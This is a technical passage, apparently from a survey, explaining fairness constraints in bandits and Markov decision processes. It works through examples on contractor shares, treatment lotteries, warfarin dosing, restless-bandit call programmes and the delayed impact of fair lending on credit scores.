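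Regret against the best permitted policy leaves out the loss caused by the constraint itself, so the city should report the price of fairness, here 0.10/0.90 or 11%, separately from the learning regret. It can also divide this loss between the floors. The weakest contractor's floor accounts for 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 per round, and the middle contractor's for 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

Minimum shares make learning easier because every contractor keeps getting jobs, which improves the city's estimates without deliberate exploration. The chance of ranking the contractors wrongly then falls exponentially, so the total loss from such mistakes levels off.

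Constraints of this kind differ in when the minimum must hold. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) review several versions in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*. Chen and colleagues (2020) set a minimum on each option's probability of selection, while Patil and colleagues (2021) set one on its actual share of the rounds. Li and colleagues (2019) require the minimum only in the long run, and enforce it with a counter for each option. With a minimum of 20%, the counter would rise by 0.2 in every round and fall by 1 whenever the option is selected, and options with high counters would get priority. A long-run minimum could still leave a contractor without work for its first few months, which a small firm might not survive.

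### Similar people, similar chances

In many programmes, the people who need protection are those who arrive, not the options. Xue and colleagues study a choice between two treatments, where the better one depends on a person's features x, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the probability that a person with features x gets treatment 1. For every possible pair of people, they require

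|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

This is a Lipschitz constraint, and a smaller L makes it stricter. With one feature and L = 2, two patients whose scores differ by 0.05 must have chances within 10 percentage points of each other.

Without the constraint, the best policy gives treatment 1 to everyone on one side of a boundary and treatment 2 to everyone on the other. The constraint makes the probability of treatment 1 change gradually instead, so a lottery decides the treatment of patients near the boundary. Suppose patients' scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the advantage of treatment 1 is x − 0.5. The best fair policy then gives treatment 1 with probability p(x) = 0.5 + L(x − 0.5), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

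Always choosing the better treatment gives an average gain of 0.125 over tossing a coin. For L of at least 1, the constraint reduces this gain by 1/(24L²), which is a third of the gain at L = 1, 8% at L = 2 and 2% at L = 4. The loss is proportional to 1/L² because both the share of people on the ramp and their average loss are proportional to 1/L. Xue and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/L² more generally, once L is large enough.

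The constraint also makes the best policy much harder to learn. Without it, the system only has to find the boundary, which depends on one coefficient per feature and a constant. The best constrained policy also depends on how many people are on each side of the boundary. If most people near one part of the boundary do slightly better with treatment 1, the best ramp there shifts in their favour. With d features, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and the best shift can vary from point to point. So even if the system already knows exactly how well each treatment works, it still has to learn the shift as a function of position on the boundary.

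| Number of features | Regret grows in proportion to | People needed to halve the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | √T | 4 times as many |
| 4 | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
| 10 | T^(8/9) | 512 times as many |

These rates leave out logarithmic factors. Xue and colleagues prove that no algorithm satisfying the constraint can improve on them in the worst case when distance is the sum of the differences in each feature.

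The main algorithm starts by assigning each person a treatment by coin toss, for a number of rounds roughly proportional to √T. It then updates its policy each time the number of people has doubled. Each update solves a linear program with one probability for every past person and a limit on how much the probabilities can differ for every pair. 10,000 past people form about 50 million pairs. If the features are continuous, the algorithm needs no further deliberate exploration, because the lotteries near the boundary keep producing data on both treatments.

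The slow rates may not appear in practice. In simulations with four features and a symmetric population, regret grew at close to √T. It grew at about T^0.65 in a case designed so that the best ramp varied along the boundary.

They also tested the algorithm on census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. After 32,768 people, it had been right 74.3% of the time with L = 0.25 and 76.8% with L = 4. On a dataset about employment status, the figures were 54.0% and 57.5%. Both tests calculated distance from three statistical summaries of a person's features.

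### Who bears the cost of exploration

Even if the system ends up with the best policy for everyone, some groups may have lost more than others from the exploration needed to find it. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies this problem with a grouped bandit, in which each group has its own set of available options but the system learns from data shared across all groups.

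In their simplest example, patients in group A can take treatment 1 or 2, and patients in group B can take treatment 1 or 3. Suppose the average benefits of treatments 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.5 and 0.7. Treatment 1 is the worst option for both groups, but the hospital has to try it often enough to be sure of that. Each trial of treatment 1 reduces the average benefit by 0.5 for a patient in group A and by 0.7 for a patient in group B, so the hospital minimises total regret by running all the trials on group A.

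UCB produces this result without anyone intending it. The upper confidence bound for treatment 1 rises slowly while no patient receives the treatment. When the bound passes 0.5, UCB gives the treatment to a patient in group A, and the bound falls again. The bound therefore almost never reaches 0.7, the level at which a patient in group B would get treatment 1.

Baek and Farias prove that this happens under any policy that minimises total regret in the long run. The group whose best available option is worse than the other groups' gains nothing from the shared data, because its regret is the same as if it had learned alone. The conflict does not arise if a treatment that is bad for one group is the best one for another, because the second group takes it anyway and the first learns from the results without adding to anyone's regret.

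To share the cost, they use the Nash bargaining solution, which comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of how parties should divide the gains from cooperation. It is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- No other outcome is better for one party without being worse for another.
- Parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- Changing the units in which a party measures its benefit makes no difference.
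- Removing outcomes that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

A group's gain here is the regret it avoids by sharing data:

maximise the sum over groups of log(regret if the group learned alone − regret in the shared system)

This is proportional fairness applied to the savings, so the solution gives every group some saving if that is possible.

In the example, the formulas of Baek and Farias give the following long-run regrets, in multiples of log T:

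| Policy | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

To be sure about group A, the hospital needs about 8 log T trials of treatment 1, whichever group the patients come from. Under the Nash solution, patients from group B take part in about a quarter of them. This raises total regret by 10% and gives up 14% of the saving from shared data. In a simulation with 3,000 patients, Baek and Farias found that total regret rose by only 4.7%.

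The PF-UCB algorithm keeps estimating each group's fair share of the trials of each option. When a patient arrives, it assigns an option that UCB would currently choose for some group and for which the patient's own group has done less than its fair share of the trials. If there is no such option, it assigns the one that looks best for the patient.

The savings lost to fairness depend on which options the groups share. In random problems, the median loss was 7% with three groups and 1.5% with 50. In problems where one group shared an inferior option with each of the others, the median loss rose from 33% to 52%.

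### The warfarin study

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another. Baek and Farias used data on 5,700 patients from nine countries to build a bandit with three dose levels. The dataset includes the dose that doctors eventually found for each patient. The table shows long-run regret, again in multiples of log T, for three racial groups, which the paper labels only by letter.

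| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

With the lowest total regret, group C bore 90% of the cost and saved only 7.6 compared with learning alone. The Nash solution raised its saving to 24.6, while total regret rose by only 1%. Group B paid for most of this, as its saving fell from 69.2 to 49.4. (The paper's discussion names group B as the one that gained, but its own figures show that group C did.)

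When the researchers divided the patients by age, the saving for those under 70 rose from 13.1 to 15.4, and the saving for older patients fell from 54.9 to 48.7. The total saving fell by about 6%.

These figures are calculated for the very long run from a linear model of the right dose. They do not show how many patients would get a wrong dose in a real trial. The Nash solution does not equalise the burden, since group C still bears about two thirds of it.

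### Minimising the largest regret

In *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, Blanchard and Goyal (2025) instead minimise the largest regret of any group. In the earlier example with two groups and three treatments, this would give each group a regret of 2.33 log T, for a total of 4.67 log T.

Unlike the Nash solution, this objective does not depend on how a group would have done alone. Suppose treatment 3 has an average benefit of 0.9 instead of 0.7. Group B's regret would then be 2.22 log T if it learned alone, but 2.57 log T if the two groups' regrets were equalised, so group B would be better off leaving the shared system.

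Blanchard and Goyal's algorithm, Col-UCB, first tries every option a minimum number of times. In each later round, it lists the options that might still be best for some group and solves a linear program to divide the trials among the groups. The program maximizes the number of trials of the least-tested option on the list. It also limits each group's expected loss in that round, so a group for which these options are clearly bad takes part less in the trials. The limit tightens as data accumulate.

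Col-UCB's worst-case result is within a factor of about log² T of the best possible. This guarantee holds for any number of rounds T, whereas Baek and Farias's theory applies in the limit as T grows. Sharing data helps when groups have options in common. If they have none in common, each group's regret is of order √(kT), as if it had learned alone. Regret falls to order √(kT/G) when all G groups share the same k options, so each of 25 groups would have about a fifth of the regret it would have alone.

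Both methods assign each person to one group. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, consider people who belong to several. They show why a recommender may need to use group membership. If two thirds of users value only one item and the other third value only another, a system that ignores groups can satisfy at most two thirds of users, however long it learns. Learning separately for every combination of groups avoids this, but ten yes-or-no characteristics give up to 1,024 combinations, many with few people. Ling and Ziani also tested methods that pool data within each group. Pooling worked better than separate learning when people in a combination had similar tastes to the wider group, and worse when their tastes differed.

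### Earlier and later customers

A learning system changes its policy over time, so it may treat two identical people differently because they arrived on different days. Xue and colleagues' constraint does not prevent this, since it compares people only under the policy in force at the time.

Salem, Gupta and Kamble (2025), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision*, require decisions to be envy-free across groups and over time, meaning that no group should prefer the decision another group gets now or any group got in the past. A shop learning what price to charge therefore cannot run ordinary experiments. A customer who pays $14 after others paid $10 would prefer the earlier price, so the price may fall but never rise.

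Suppose the shop's true profit at price p is p × (20 − p), which is highest at $10, where it equals 100. The shop does not know this and starts at $15. If it cuts the price in steps of $4, it reaches $11, where profit is 99. But if noisy sales data lead it to cut once more, it earns only 91 at $7 and can never raise the price again. With steps of $1, one cut too many would take the price to $9, where profit is still 99. However, the shop then needs more steps, and has to collect data at each one while the price is still too high.

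Salem and colleagues show that, for sufficiently smooth problems, an algorithm can meet this constraint with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is about the same regret as without the constraint.

Gupta and Kamble (2021) had earlier proposed a version for individuals, called fairness in hindsight. It limits how much worse, but not how much better, a person may be treated than a similar person in the past. Their algorithm's regret also grows more slowly than T, so the average loss shrinks to zero. Both requirements protect people who arrive later, but the shop's first customers, who paid $15, still have reason to complain.

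### Adding a budget

Most operations problems also have a budget. In the simulated programme of free rides to court, for example, the office has a fixed amount to spend and may want to spend similar amounts on different groups. If it does not yet know how much each ride helps, it has to learn this while keeping to both limits. This is a contextual bandit with knapsacks, a problem in which each action has a reward and one or more costs, and the total of each cost must stay within a limit.

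*Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness* (2023) treats fairness as another cost. With two groups of equal size, a dollar spent on group A counts as +1 and a dollar on group B counts as −1. The total must stay between −D and D, where D is the largest gap the office accepts. This requires two constraints, both with costs that can be negative, unlike those in ordinary budget problems.

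The solution again uses prices. For each client, the office computes

score = estimated benefit − (budget price × cost) − (fairness price × signed cost)

and takes the action with the highest score. As in refugee assignment, the office adjusts the prices as it goes. The fairness price rises as spending on group A gets ahead of spending on group B.

Suppose a ride costs $20 and raises a client's chance of appearing in court by 0.18, and the budget price is 0.008 per dollar. Without a fairness constraint, the score is 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02, so the client gets a ride. Suppose also that spending on group A is ahead and the fairness price is 0.002 per dollar. A client from group A then has a score of 0.18 − 0.16 − 0.04 = −0.02 and gets no ride. For a client from group B, the signed cost in the fairness term is −$20, so the score is 0.18 − 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.06 and the client gets a ride.

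D has to be small, which makes the problem hard. Even if the office treats both groups alike, chance differences between clients produce a total gap of order √T, so a limit much below that is unrealistic. A limit proportional to T would be far too loose. With a million clients, the chance gap is about 1,000 units, while a limit of 0.01 units per client would allow 10,000. Earlier methods needed limits of order T^(3/4) or larger, but the new method works with limits of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

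It also does not require an action that uses none of the budget. In an ordinary budget problem, a system can stop spending once its budget runs out, but stopping does not help with fairness because it leaves any gap between the groups unchanged.

With high probability, the totals satisfy both kinds of constraint together, and regret against the best policy that meets the constraints is of order √T if the system can estimate benefits and costs fast enough. The regret bound also grows with the shadow prices of the constraints, so a tight budget combined with a demanding fairness limit can increase regret as well as lower the best achievable benefit. The limits apply to totals over the whole period, so one group can still be behind for months if later spending makes up the difference.

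## Writing and solving fairness constraints in Markov decision processes

In a bandit, decisions do not change the options' success rates, but in many programmes each decision changes the person it concerns. A patient who gets a reminder call this month may still be taking their medicine next month and not need another call.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models such a sequence of decisions. In each period the person is in a state s, the decision-maker takes an action a, and the person moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Taking action a in state s also produces a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

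*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) separates the decision-maker's reward, such as a bank's profit, from the benefit to the person affected, such as getting a loan. The policy maximises the reward, subject to a fairness constraint that compares the benefit between groups.

### The occupancy program

Optimising the probabilities π(a | s) directly is difficult because they also determine how often people are in each state. The total reward therefore contains products of unknown quantities. The standard solution is to optimise the occupancy measure x(s, a), the long-run share of periods in which a person is in state s and the decision-maker takes action a:

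maximise the sum of all r(s, a) × x(s, a)

subject to: for every state s′, the sum over a of x(s′, a) equals the sum over s and a of x(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a)

all the x's add up to 1, and none is negative

The first constraint says that people enter each state as often as they occupy it. Everything is linear in x, so this is a linear program. Its solution gives the policy by division:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / (sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′)

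If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per period, the right-hand side of the first constraint becomes (1 − γ) × (share starting in s′) + γ × (the same inflow as before).

A group's average benefit is the sum of its members' benefits, weighted by x, divided by the group's share of the population. If nobody changes group, that share is constant, so a limit on the difference between two groups' averages is one more linear constraint, whether it concerns services or outcomes. Wen and colleagues prove that the resulting program finds the best fair policy whenever one exists. For problems with too many states to list, they search over policies by simulation, which may find only a locally best policy.

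### A programme that calls lapsed members

Suppose a health programme has two groups of equal size, A and B. Each member is either engaged or lapsed, and the programme calls only lapsed members. A call re-engages a member of A with probability 0.6 and a member of B with probability 0.4. Each month, an engaged member lapses with probability 0.3 in A and 0.4 in B. Lapsed members who get no call stay lapsed.

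Let y be a group's monthly number of calls per member, and e the share of its members who are engaged. In the long run, as many members re-engage as lapse:

group A: 0.6y = 0.3e, so e = 2y

group B: 0.4y = 0.4e, so e = y

A call therefore produces an average of two months of engagement in group A and one in group B. The budget limits the sum of the two groups' call rates to 0.3.

| Rule | Calls per member, A and B | Engaged, A and B | Chance of a call if lapsed, A and B | Price of fairness |
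|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.30 and 0 | 60% and 0% | 75% and 0% | 0% |
| Equal call rates | 0.15 and 0.15 | 30% and 15% | 21% and 18% | 25% |
| Equal engagement | 0.10 and 0.20 | 20% and 20% | 12.5% and 25% | 33% |

If A and B receive calls at the same rate, A's engagement rate is twice B's. To equalise engagement, the programme has to give B twice as many calls as A. If it instead allows A's engagement rate to exceed B's by ε, the sum of the two rates rises by ε/3, so the shadow price of the fairness constraint is one third.

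The programme might prefer to give every lapsed member the same chance of a call. That chance is y / (1 − e), a ratio of variable quantities, so the requirement is not linear. This example is small enough to solve easily by hand. Each lapsed member has a 19% chance of a call, engagement is 28% in A and 16% in B, and the price of fairness is 27%.

### Lotteries and impossible requirements

An MDP without added constraints always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Wen and colleagues show that this is no longer true with a fairness constraint. In the example, the budget alone forces a lottery in group A, because the programme can call only 75% of that group's lapsed members each month. Requiring equal engagement adds a second lottery, in group B.

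There may also be no fair policy. Suppose that 20% of lapsed members in A returned each month without a call. A's engagement would then be 40% with no calls, while spending the whole budget on B would raise B's engagement to only 30%. In a one-off allocation, giving nobody anything always satisfies an equality constraint, but it may not when outcomes also change without any action. Wen and colleagues prove that a fair policy always exists if the benefit depends only on the action, as with call rates, because a policy that does not depend on anyone's state satisfies the constraint.

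### Per action, per period or over the whole horizon

The constraints so far apply to averages over the whole horizon, which can hide long periods of inequality. Suppose everyone in the programme starts out engaged, and the programme uses the policy for equal engagement from the first month. Group A is then ahead by 10 percentage points after one month, 11 after two and 5 after five, before the gap fades. The first gap is unavoidable because nobody has lapsed at the start, so there is no one to call.

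A constraint can instead apply in every period. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) gives each period its own occupancy variables and limits the difference in selection rates in that period. These limits are linear, but the program grows with the number of periods. If the decision-maker cannot see part of the state, such as whether an applicant is qualified, the policy must select qualified and unqualified applicants with the same visible features at the same rate. This requirement complicates the program further because it equates two ratios of variables.

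Per-period limits can also protect staff. In *Fairness for Workers Who Pull the Arms*, Biswas, Killian and colleagues (2023) plan tasks such as anti-poaching patrols and cap the difference in workload between any two workers in every period. The cap must be at least as large as the biggest single task, or it may be impossible to meet.

The strictest option is to apply fairness to each action. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) does this by extending the bandit rule against favouring a worse option. In every state, the system may choose one action with a higher probability than another only if the first action's long-term reward is higher. As in a bandit, the rule applies even while the system is still learning.

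An optimal policy that obeys the rule always exists, so a decision-maker who already knows the process loses no reward by following it. But learning under the rule can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a chain of states. In each state, one action moves a step forward and the other returns to the start. The reward is 0.5 everywhere except in the last state, where it may be 0.5 or 1.

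Until the system has reached the last state, it cannot determine whether moving forward is better, so the fairness rule requires it to choose between the two actions with equal probability. Reaching the end of a chain of 20 states takes 19 forward moves in a row. Under the rule this takes about a million rounds on average, while a system without the rule could do it in 19.

Allowing slightly unequal probabilities does not remove this problem. Allowing the system to favour a slightly worse action makes the learning time polynomial in the number of states, but still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

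The rule also does little for group B. Calling lapsed members of A produces more engagement, so the rule lets the programme call only them. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that the rule even allows a firm to choose group A whenever A is better and to toss a coin whenever B is better.

### Fairness that depends on the past

Suppose a mobile clinic can visit one of two identical villages each month. The state is the same every month, so the fairest policy that depends only on the state is to toss a coin. Each village then gets six visits a year on average, but the chance that each gets exactly six is only 23%. If the policy can also depend on which village was visited last, the clinic can alternate between them and visit each exactly six times.

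A policy therefore needs no memory when the requirement concerns expected totals, but may need it when the requirement concerns what people actually receive. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, call such requirements non-Markovian because whether a decision is fair depends on earlier ones. They also point out that people often judge fairness during a process as well as at its end, and they distinguish long-term, anytime, periodic and bounded versions of fairness.

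The usual remedy is to expand the state to include a record of the past, such as the number of visits each village has had. The problem is then an ordinary MDP again, but a much larger one. With ten villages and a count from 0 to 12 for each, the record alone can take up to 13¹⁰ values, or about 138 billion, and this number grows with each additional month.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) keeps the record within fixed bounds by giving older events less weight. For example, the clinic could multiply each village's record by 0.9 every month and add 1 for a visit. The record would never exceed 10, however long the programme ran. The drawback is that old inequalities gradually stop affecting the record. A visit a year ago would count for 28% of a visit today, so a village that the clinic neglected two years ago would have almost no claim to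 extra visits now.

Designers can also use a record of what each person has received so far to adjust a system that is already in use. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) starts from values that a system has learned for its usual objective. It uses the record to estimate how much each possible action would improve a fairness measure, and adjusts the action's value accordingly.

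Suppose we measure fairness by the sum of the logarithms of what people have received, and two people have so far received 1 and 10. A resource is worth 1 to the first person and 2 to the second. Giving it to the second person maximises the total, but the fairness gain is log 2 − log 1 = 0.69 for the first and log 12 − log 10 = 0.18 for the second. If the score is (1 − β) × value + β × fairness gain, the first person gets the resource once β is above about 0.66. A further term discourages people who are already well off from taking resources that others need.

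This method needs no retraining, and Kumar and Yeoh report good results in ride-sharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation. But the values are learned for a system that keeps making its usual decisions, and the adjustment changes those decisions.

### Many people sharing a budget

The calling programme treated each group as a whole. To plan for individuals, a modeller can use a weakly coupled MDP, which gives each person a separate process and links the processes only through shared budgets. If person n's action uses dₙ(aₙ) units of a resource, then in every period

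d₁(a₁) + … + d_N(a_N) ≤ b

Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, use the generalised Gini function as the objective. Let v₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍N₎ be the people's expected total rewards, sorted from lowest to highest. The function is

w₁v₍₁₎ + … + w_N v₍N₎

The weights add up to 1, and no weight is larger than the one before it, so worse-off people count for at least as much as better-off ones. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest value gives max-min fairness.

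In the calling programme, with the groups' engagement rates as the two values, the best plan gives every call to A if w₁ is below 2/3 and equalises engagement if w₁ is above 2/3. With weights of exactly 2/3 and 1/3, all three rules in the table have the same value, 0.2.

The function also fits into the occupancy program. Let vⱼ be the expected total reward of person j, which is linear in x. The modeller adds variables λᵢ and νⱼ and solves

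maximise the sum of all λᵢ and νⱼ

subject to: λᵢ + νⱼ ≤ wᵢvⱼ for every i and j, together with the flow constraints on x

As in Tsang and Shehadeh's method for convex fairness measures, the constraints cover every possible order of the values, so there is no need to sort them in advance. The inequality is reversed because the Gini function is the smallest of the possible weighted sums, not the largest.

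The program is hard to solve because the state now lists everyone's individual state, which makes the program very large. In Tu and colleagues' test problem, N machines wear out through three stages and replacements are limited. The program has N² + 3ᴺ constraints, which is 268 for five machines, about 59,000 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

### Why identical people make the problem easier

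Tu and colleagues prove that the problem is much simpler when everyone is identical, meaning that all the individual processes are the same, each action uses the same resources for everyone, and swapping people's names does not change the probabilities of the starting states.

Reordering the names of the people in any policy gives a new policy with the same total reward, but with the individual rewards reordered among them. The average of the occupancy measures over all possible reorderings also satisfies the flow constraints, because they are linear, so some policy produces it. Under that policy, everyone has the same expected reward, equal to the average reward per person under the original policy.

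The Gini function puts larger weights on smaller values, so it never exceeds the average, and it equals the average when all the values are equal. A policy that maximises the total and treats people symmetrically is therefore optimal for every choice of weights. A planner can ignore the weights, maximise the total and break ties at random.

Symmetry also shrinks the problem because the planner needs to know only how many machines are at each stage. Ten machines with three stages have 59,049 joint states but only 66 sets of counts. Tu and colleagues trained a neural network on these counts. In one test with five machines, the network scored 13.28 after training on several problem sizes at once, compared with a best possible Gini score of 13.77. Replacing the machines in strict rotation scored 11.87. Rotation replaces every machine the same number of times, but sometimes when the machine does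 not need it.

The result fails when people differ, because swapping a member of group A with a member of group B then changes the total reward, and the policy with the largest total leaves B with nothing. It also fails if the programme starts with particular people in a better state than others. Even when the result holds, it equalises only expected rewards, so identical people can still receive very different rewards.

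### Adding a platform

Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, extended the result to systems with a central process of their own. A taxi platform, for example, sets prices and has a queue of customers, and both affect every driver. The objective is

platform's expected reward + λ × fairness of the drivers' expected rewards

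If the drivers are identical and the platform's process does not depend on which driver does what, the planner can replace the fairness term with the drivers' average reward. The proof covers any fairness function that is concave, never decreases when a driver's reward increases, stays the same when drivers swap rewards, and equals c when every driver receives c. The Gini function meets these conditions, and so does alpha-fairness after rescaling.

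They tested the method in a simulation based on New York taxi records, with 15 zones and 60 to 300 taxis. It scored 19% to 26% higher than a method that also learned prices but optimised each round of dispatching separately. A rule that gave priority to the lowest-earning drivers scored far lower, 260 against 421 with 60 taxis. But it used a fixed, high price, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the priority rule.

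Another test shows that choosing randomly between identical people matters in practice. The trained policy decides how many taxis take each action, and a separate step decides which ones. When that step always picked the lowest-numbered taxis instead of choosing at random, average earnings were similar but the Gini score was clearly lower.

The extension still requires identical drivers. Tu and colleagues suggest sorting people into a few types and keeping the symmetry within each type. The planner would then have to decide how to balance welfare between types, as with groups A and B in the calling programme.

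### Restless bandits and index policies

A restless bandit is a weakly coupled MDP with two actions, intervene or wait, and a budget of k interventions per period. It is "restless" because people's states change even when the decision-maker waits. Researchers have used it to plan support for tuberculosis patients and health calls to pregnant women.

Finding the best policy is intractable in general, so planners usually rely on the Whittle index. If the programme received a payment for every month in which it left a member alone, the index of the member's state would be the payment at which intervening and waiting are equally good. The planner can compute the index for each person separately, and then intervenes with the k people whose indices are highest. Under some technical conditions, this policy is close to optimal when there are many people.

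In the calling programme, a member of A who gets a call whenever they lapse is engaged two thirds of the time and needs no call in those months. Calling them whenever they lapse therefore has value 2/3 + (2/3)m, and never calling them has value m. These are equal at m = 2, so the index for A is 2. For a member of B, the equation is 1/2 + (1/2)m = m, so the index is 1. The indices match the months of engagement that each call produces, and the programme calls every lapsed member of A before any member of B. Group A can use up the whole budget, so group B gets no calls.

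The same thing happens in larger simulations. In *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Li and Varakantham (2022) simulated 100 people with ten interventions per period for 1,000 periods. An equal split would have given each person 100 interventions, but under the index policy almost half of them received none. In *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) stress that such people would also benefit from an intervention. The policy leaves them out because others would benefit more.

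### Guaranteed interventions and probability floors

Li and Varakantham guarantee each person a minimum number of interventions in every window of a given length. Their algorithm follows the index until someone is about to miss the minimum, and then intervenes with that person. They prove that waiting until the last moment is optimal under certain conditions on the transition probabilities.

In their tests, the guarantee reduced performance slightly with windows of 30 or 50 periods but substantially with windows of 15. The strictest requirement, two interventions for each of 100 people within 15 periods, was impossible to meet because it needed 200 interventions and ten per period provide only about 150. A planner should check that capacity covers the required interventions before blaming fairness for a poor result.

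A guarantee per window also prevents the planner from treating people separately, since several people may be due at once. Herlihy and colleagues therefore guarantee a minimum probability instead. In every period, each person i has a fixed probability pᵢ of receiving an intervention, where each pᵢ is at least ℓ and the probabilities add up to k. They compute each person's long-run share of time in the good state as a function of pᵢ, then choose the probabilities that maximise the sum of these shares. A sampling method picks exactly k people per period while preserving each person's probability.

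The simulation had 100 people and 20 interventions per period for 180 periods. In the table, benefit is scaled so that 0% is the benefit with no interventions and 100% is the benefit under the index policy. Unevenness is the distance between a policy's split of interventions and an equal split, as a percentage of that distance for the index policy.

| Policy | Benefit | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|
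| Whittle index | 100% | 100% |
| Floor of 0.056 per period | 88.7% | 81.8% |
| At least once every 18 periods | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| Floor of 0.1 per period | 80.8% | 60.0% |
| At least once every 10 periods | 81.5% | 52.7% |
| Strict rotation | 57.0% | 0% |

The rows for "at least once" show a simple method that reserves some interventions at random times for people who have not yet had their minimum. It did slightly better than the matching floor on both measures, although it has not been proven optimal. It also gives a firmer guarantee than a floor does, since someone at a floor of 0.1 still has a 4% chance of getting nothing for 30 periods.

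Fixed probabilities do not depend on people's current states. This reduced the benefit only slightly in Herlihy and colleagues' simulation, where their method kept 97% of the benefit when they removed the floor. The loss would be much larger in the calling programme, because many calls would go to members who are already engaged. Even without a floor, the best fixed probabilities would give engagement of about 33% in A and 5% in B, compared with 60% and 0% when the programme calls only lapsed members.

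A uniform floor also does not depend on how much each person benefits. Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, propose making each person's chance of intervention proportional to merit, defined as the long-run share of time they spend in the good state with constant intervention minus the share with none. Merit is 2/3 for a member of A and 1/2 for a member of B, so their chances would be in the ratio 4 to 3. The method learns the transition probabilities as it runs. With one intervention per period, the total gap between its chances and the fair ones grows only slightly faster than √T over T rounds of learning. With several interventions per period, exact proportionality may be impossible, because someone with very high merit could need a chance above 100%.

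## When decisions change the people they are made about

A fairness constraint on selection rates can hold in every period while the groups' circumstances move further apart. In lending, the standard example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so this year's loans affect who qualifies next year.

### How equal lending can widen a gap

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Each applicant has a credit score, which determines the probability p that they repay. In the paper's test on real credit data, repaying raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The expected change from a loan is therefore

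75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

With p = 0.6, this is 45 − 60 = −15, so the loan lowers the borrower's expected score by 15 points. The expected change is zero when p = 2/3. The model assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at p = 0.8. A bank that maximises profit then refuses everyone whose expected score a loan would lower, but it also refuses people with p between two thirds and 0.8, whose expected score a loan would raise. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score if its break-even point is above the borrowers'.

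Demographic parity can remove this protection. In an invented example, group A has 800 members and group B has 200. In A, 60% of members have a 0.9 chance of repaying, compared with 20% in B, and everyone else has a 0.5 chance. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so on average it gains 0.5 from a borrower at 0.9 and loses 1.5 from one at 0.5. If it starts by lending to 20% of each group, raising both rates by one percentage point adds eight borrowers at 0.9 in A, who bring in 4, and two at 0.5 in B, who cost 3. The bank therefore keeps raising both rates until it lends to 60% of each group.

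| Rule | Lending rate, A and B | Average score change, A and B | Change in the gap | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 60% and 20% | +31.5 and +10.5 | +21 | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 60% and 60% | +31.5 and −4.5 | +36 | 46% |
| Parity, if the others' chance is 0.7 | 60% and 60% | +31.5 and +13.5 | +18 | 15% |
| Parity, if the groups are the same size | 20% and 20% | +10.5 and +10.5 | 0 | 50% |

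In the second row, the bank gives up almost half its profit and group B ends up worse off than with no constraint. If the bank follows the same rule next year, the lending rates will be equal again, but more of B's members will start with a default on their record.

Parity does not cause this harm in the last two rows. If the extra borrowers in B have a repayment chance of 0.7, the same loans raise their scores. If the groups are the same size, each extra loan to a good borrower in A requires an extra loan to a poor one in B, so the bank prefers to satisfy parity by lending less to A. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that parity can cause harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population.

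The model was tested on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with 18% of the population Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not and had nearly the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither criterion lowered that average, because the bank lent much more cautiously to everyone.

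Liu and colleagues found cases where equal opportunity causes harm and parity does not. Equal opportunity can even lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a constraint. Both criteria are more likely to help if the bank underestimates that group's scores, because it would then lend the group too little without a constraint.

### Adding more rounds

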